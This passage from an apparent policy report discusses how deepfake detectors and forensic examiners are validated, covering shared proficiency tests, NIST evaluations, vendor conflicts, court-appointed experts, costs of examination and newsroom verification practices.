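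One laboratory can't run enough of these tests to measure a low error rate. If its examiners get all 12 blind videos right in a year, their true error rate could still be as high as 22%. Twenty laboratories sharing the same material would have 240 results, and if all were correct, the average error rate would probably be below 1.3%. The Forensic Science Regulator has commissioned a shared exercise for providers who use phone-network data to estimate a phone's location. A similar yearly exercise with current synthetic media would be more informative than another written guide.

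### Independent tests of tools

A developer that tests its own product can report a misleading accuracy figure without falsifying anything. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time, and the developer tests it on ten sets of 50 pictures each. By chance, the best of the ten results will typically be about 88%. If the developer publishes only that result, buyers will overestimate the detector's accuracy.

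NIST's Media Forensics Challenge guarded against this by keeping the answers secret. Teams returned a score for each file they received, and NIST graded the results. Guan and colleagues reported in 2019 that the test collection had more than 100,000 manipulated images and 4,000 manipulated videos. In a newer programme, NIST GenAI, some teams produce synthetic material and others try to detect it. This test should go out of date more slowly, because the fakes can improve along with the detectors.

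These evaluations are more useful to researchers than to someone choosing a product for a case. Teams volunteer, and they may enter a research prototype that differs from anything on sale. The main measure has often been AUC rather than an error rate. NIST has also published a survey of techniques for authenticating and labelling content, but it doesn't test products.

NIST's own Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme takes a better approach, publishing results for named versions of write blockers and phone-copying software. Doing the same for detectors would require much more frequent tests. For example, Amped Software (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had updated the deepfake filter in its Authenticate product with many new models. An examiner who had validated the filter in February would have had to repeat at least part of the work.

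### When the vendor also trains and testifies

A forensic software company may publish its product's accuracy, train the people who use it, and supply an expert to defend it in court. If the product has a weakness, the only witnesses who understand the product well may have learned about it from its maker. Vendors also help to write standards. Of the 19 officers and members OSAC lists for its video and imaging subcommittee, two work for Amped Software and one for Magnet Forensics, another maker of forensic tools. These three can't outvote the others, most of whom work for public agencies, but they should not decide what evidence of accuracy a standard requires.

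Vendors can reasonably reply that they know their software best and see new fakes early, and that an outside test that takes a year may cover a version nobody uses any more. Excluding their staff could also leave courts with almost no experts. Tech Policy Press cites one expert's estimate that only about half a dozen companies and research firms in the United States do advanced work in media forensics. These are good reasons to let vendors testify, but they don't justify accepting a vendor's own tests as the only evidence of accuracy.

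Vendors also argue that disclosure would help competitors and forgers. Courts have dealt with a similar argument about DNA software. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, the co-founder of the company that makes the program TrueAllele testified about the program's reliability. The company refused the defence unrestricted access to the source code and said reading its 170,000 lines would take one person eight and a half years. In 2021 an appeals court ordered access under a protective order, which limits who can see the code and what they can do with it.

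Source code is less useful for evaluating a detector of synthetic media, because most of what the software has learned is in millions of numerical weights that nobody can interpret by reading. An opposing expert would gain more from a copy of the exact version used, the validation results for every test the developer ran, and permission to try the software on fresh recordings. A protective order can cover all of these. Helping forgers is a real concern for a detector on a public website, but anyone can already test a forgery against one.

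### Who can afford an examination

The National Center for State Courts (2024) warned that disputes about deepfakes could raise the cost of litigation for everyone and widen the gap in access to justice. If a tenant is arguing over a $2,000 deposit and an examiner charges $5,000, the tenant can't sensibly pay to show that the landlord's recording is false. The landlord may not be able to pay to prove that a genuine recording is authentic either, so high costs can benefit a liar on either side.

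In England and Wales the problem extends to criminal cases. Defendants need reviewers to check the prosecution's forensic work, but the Forensic Science Regulator has heard that the Legal Aid Agency often refuses to pay for peer review of the reviewers' own work. Many of these reviewers work alone or in tiny firms, and no regulation covers them. The Regulator fears that imposing requirements now could put them out of business. Waiting is probably right, but it leaves their work unchecked.

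A court can instead appoint its own expert. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this in the United States, and in most civil cases the judge can divide the fee between the parties unequally. If both sides choose the expert, as they did with the Watergate tape panel, the expert is less likely to favour whoever is paying. But an honest expert can still use a bad method, and jurors may trust a neutral expert too readily, so the poorer party still needs a few hours of advice from someone who can read the report critically.

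### No register of fabricated evidence

Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County, California, told NBC News in 2025 that she knew of no repository where courts could record cases of deepfaked evidence. She believed it was more common than public reports suggested. She may well be right, since the informant's false recording in Texas became widely known only because a judge mentioned it in a survey.

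A shared register would let judges recognize a method of forgery that another court had already exposed. It would also let examiners test their tools on fakes from actual cases, which would be better than fakes made in a laboratory. Courts would have to separate proven fabrications from accusations, or the register would mostly measure how often lawyers allege that evidence is a deepfake. They would also have to protect victims, because some of the worst fabrications are sexual. Even a good register, like the survey of federal judges, would miss the fakes that nobody challenged.

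### How news organizations check

News organizations and photography contests have little legal power, but they can refuse material whose source won't cooperate. World Press Photo checks later-round entries against the photographers' original files. In its 2015 contest, it disqualified 20% of the entries that reached the second-to-last round, up from 8% the year before.

Those figures don't measure how often news photographs deceive the public, because contest rules prohibit some changes that an editor might accept, and photographers may edit more heavily to win a prize. But the check clearly found things that people had missed when looking at the finished pictures, and it probably deters some cheating.

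Comparing a picture with its original file could not detect a false caption. The same year, World Press Photo withdrew a first prize from Giovanni Troilo for a series about the Belgian city of Charleroi, after learning that he had taken one of the pictures in Brussels. The comparison would have revealed this only if the original file contained a location.

Journalists often have no original file. The human rights organization WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic specialists who examine suspicious recordings. In 2023 the news site *Rest of World* asked for its help with two leaked audio clips of an Indian politician, Palanivel Thiagarajan, who had called them fabricated. The specialists considered the second clip authentic but reached no firm conclusion about the first, which was short and noisy.

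Sending a recording to several specialists reduces the risk that one person's error or one tool's weakness will decide the result, provided they work separately and use different methods. It also gives a small newsroom access to experts it could not employ. A service that offers this needs the same scrutiny as a laboratory. A newsroom should ask how many cases the service has handled, what share of its answers were inconclusive, and how many of its definite answers later proved wrong. A high share of inconclusive answers may mean that journalists send it the hardest cases.
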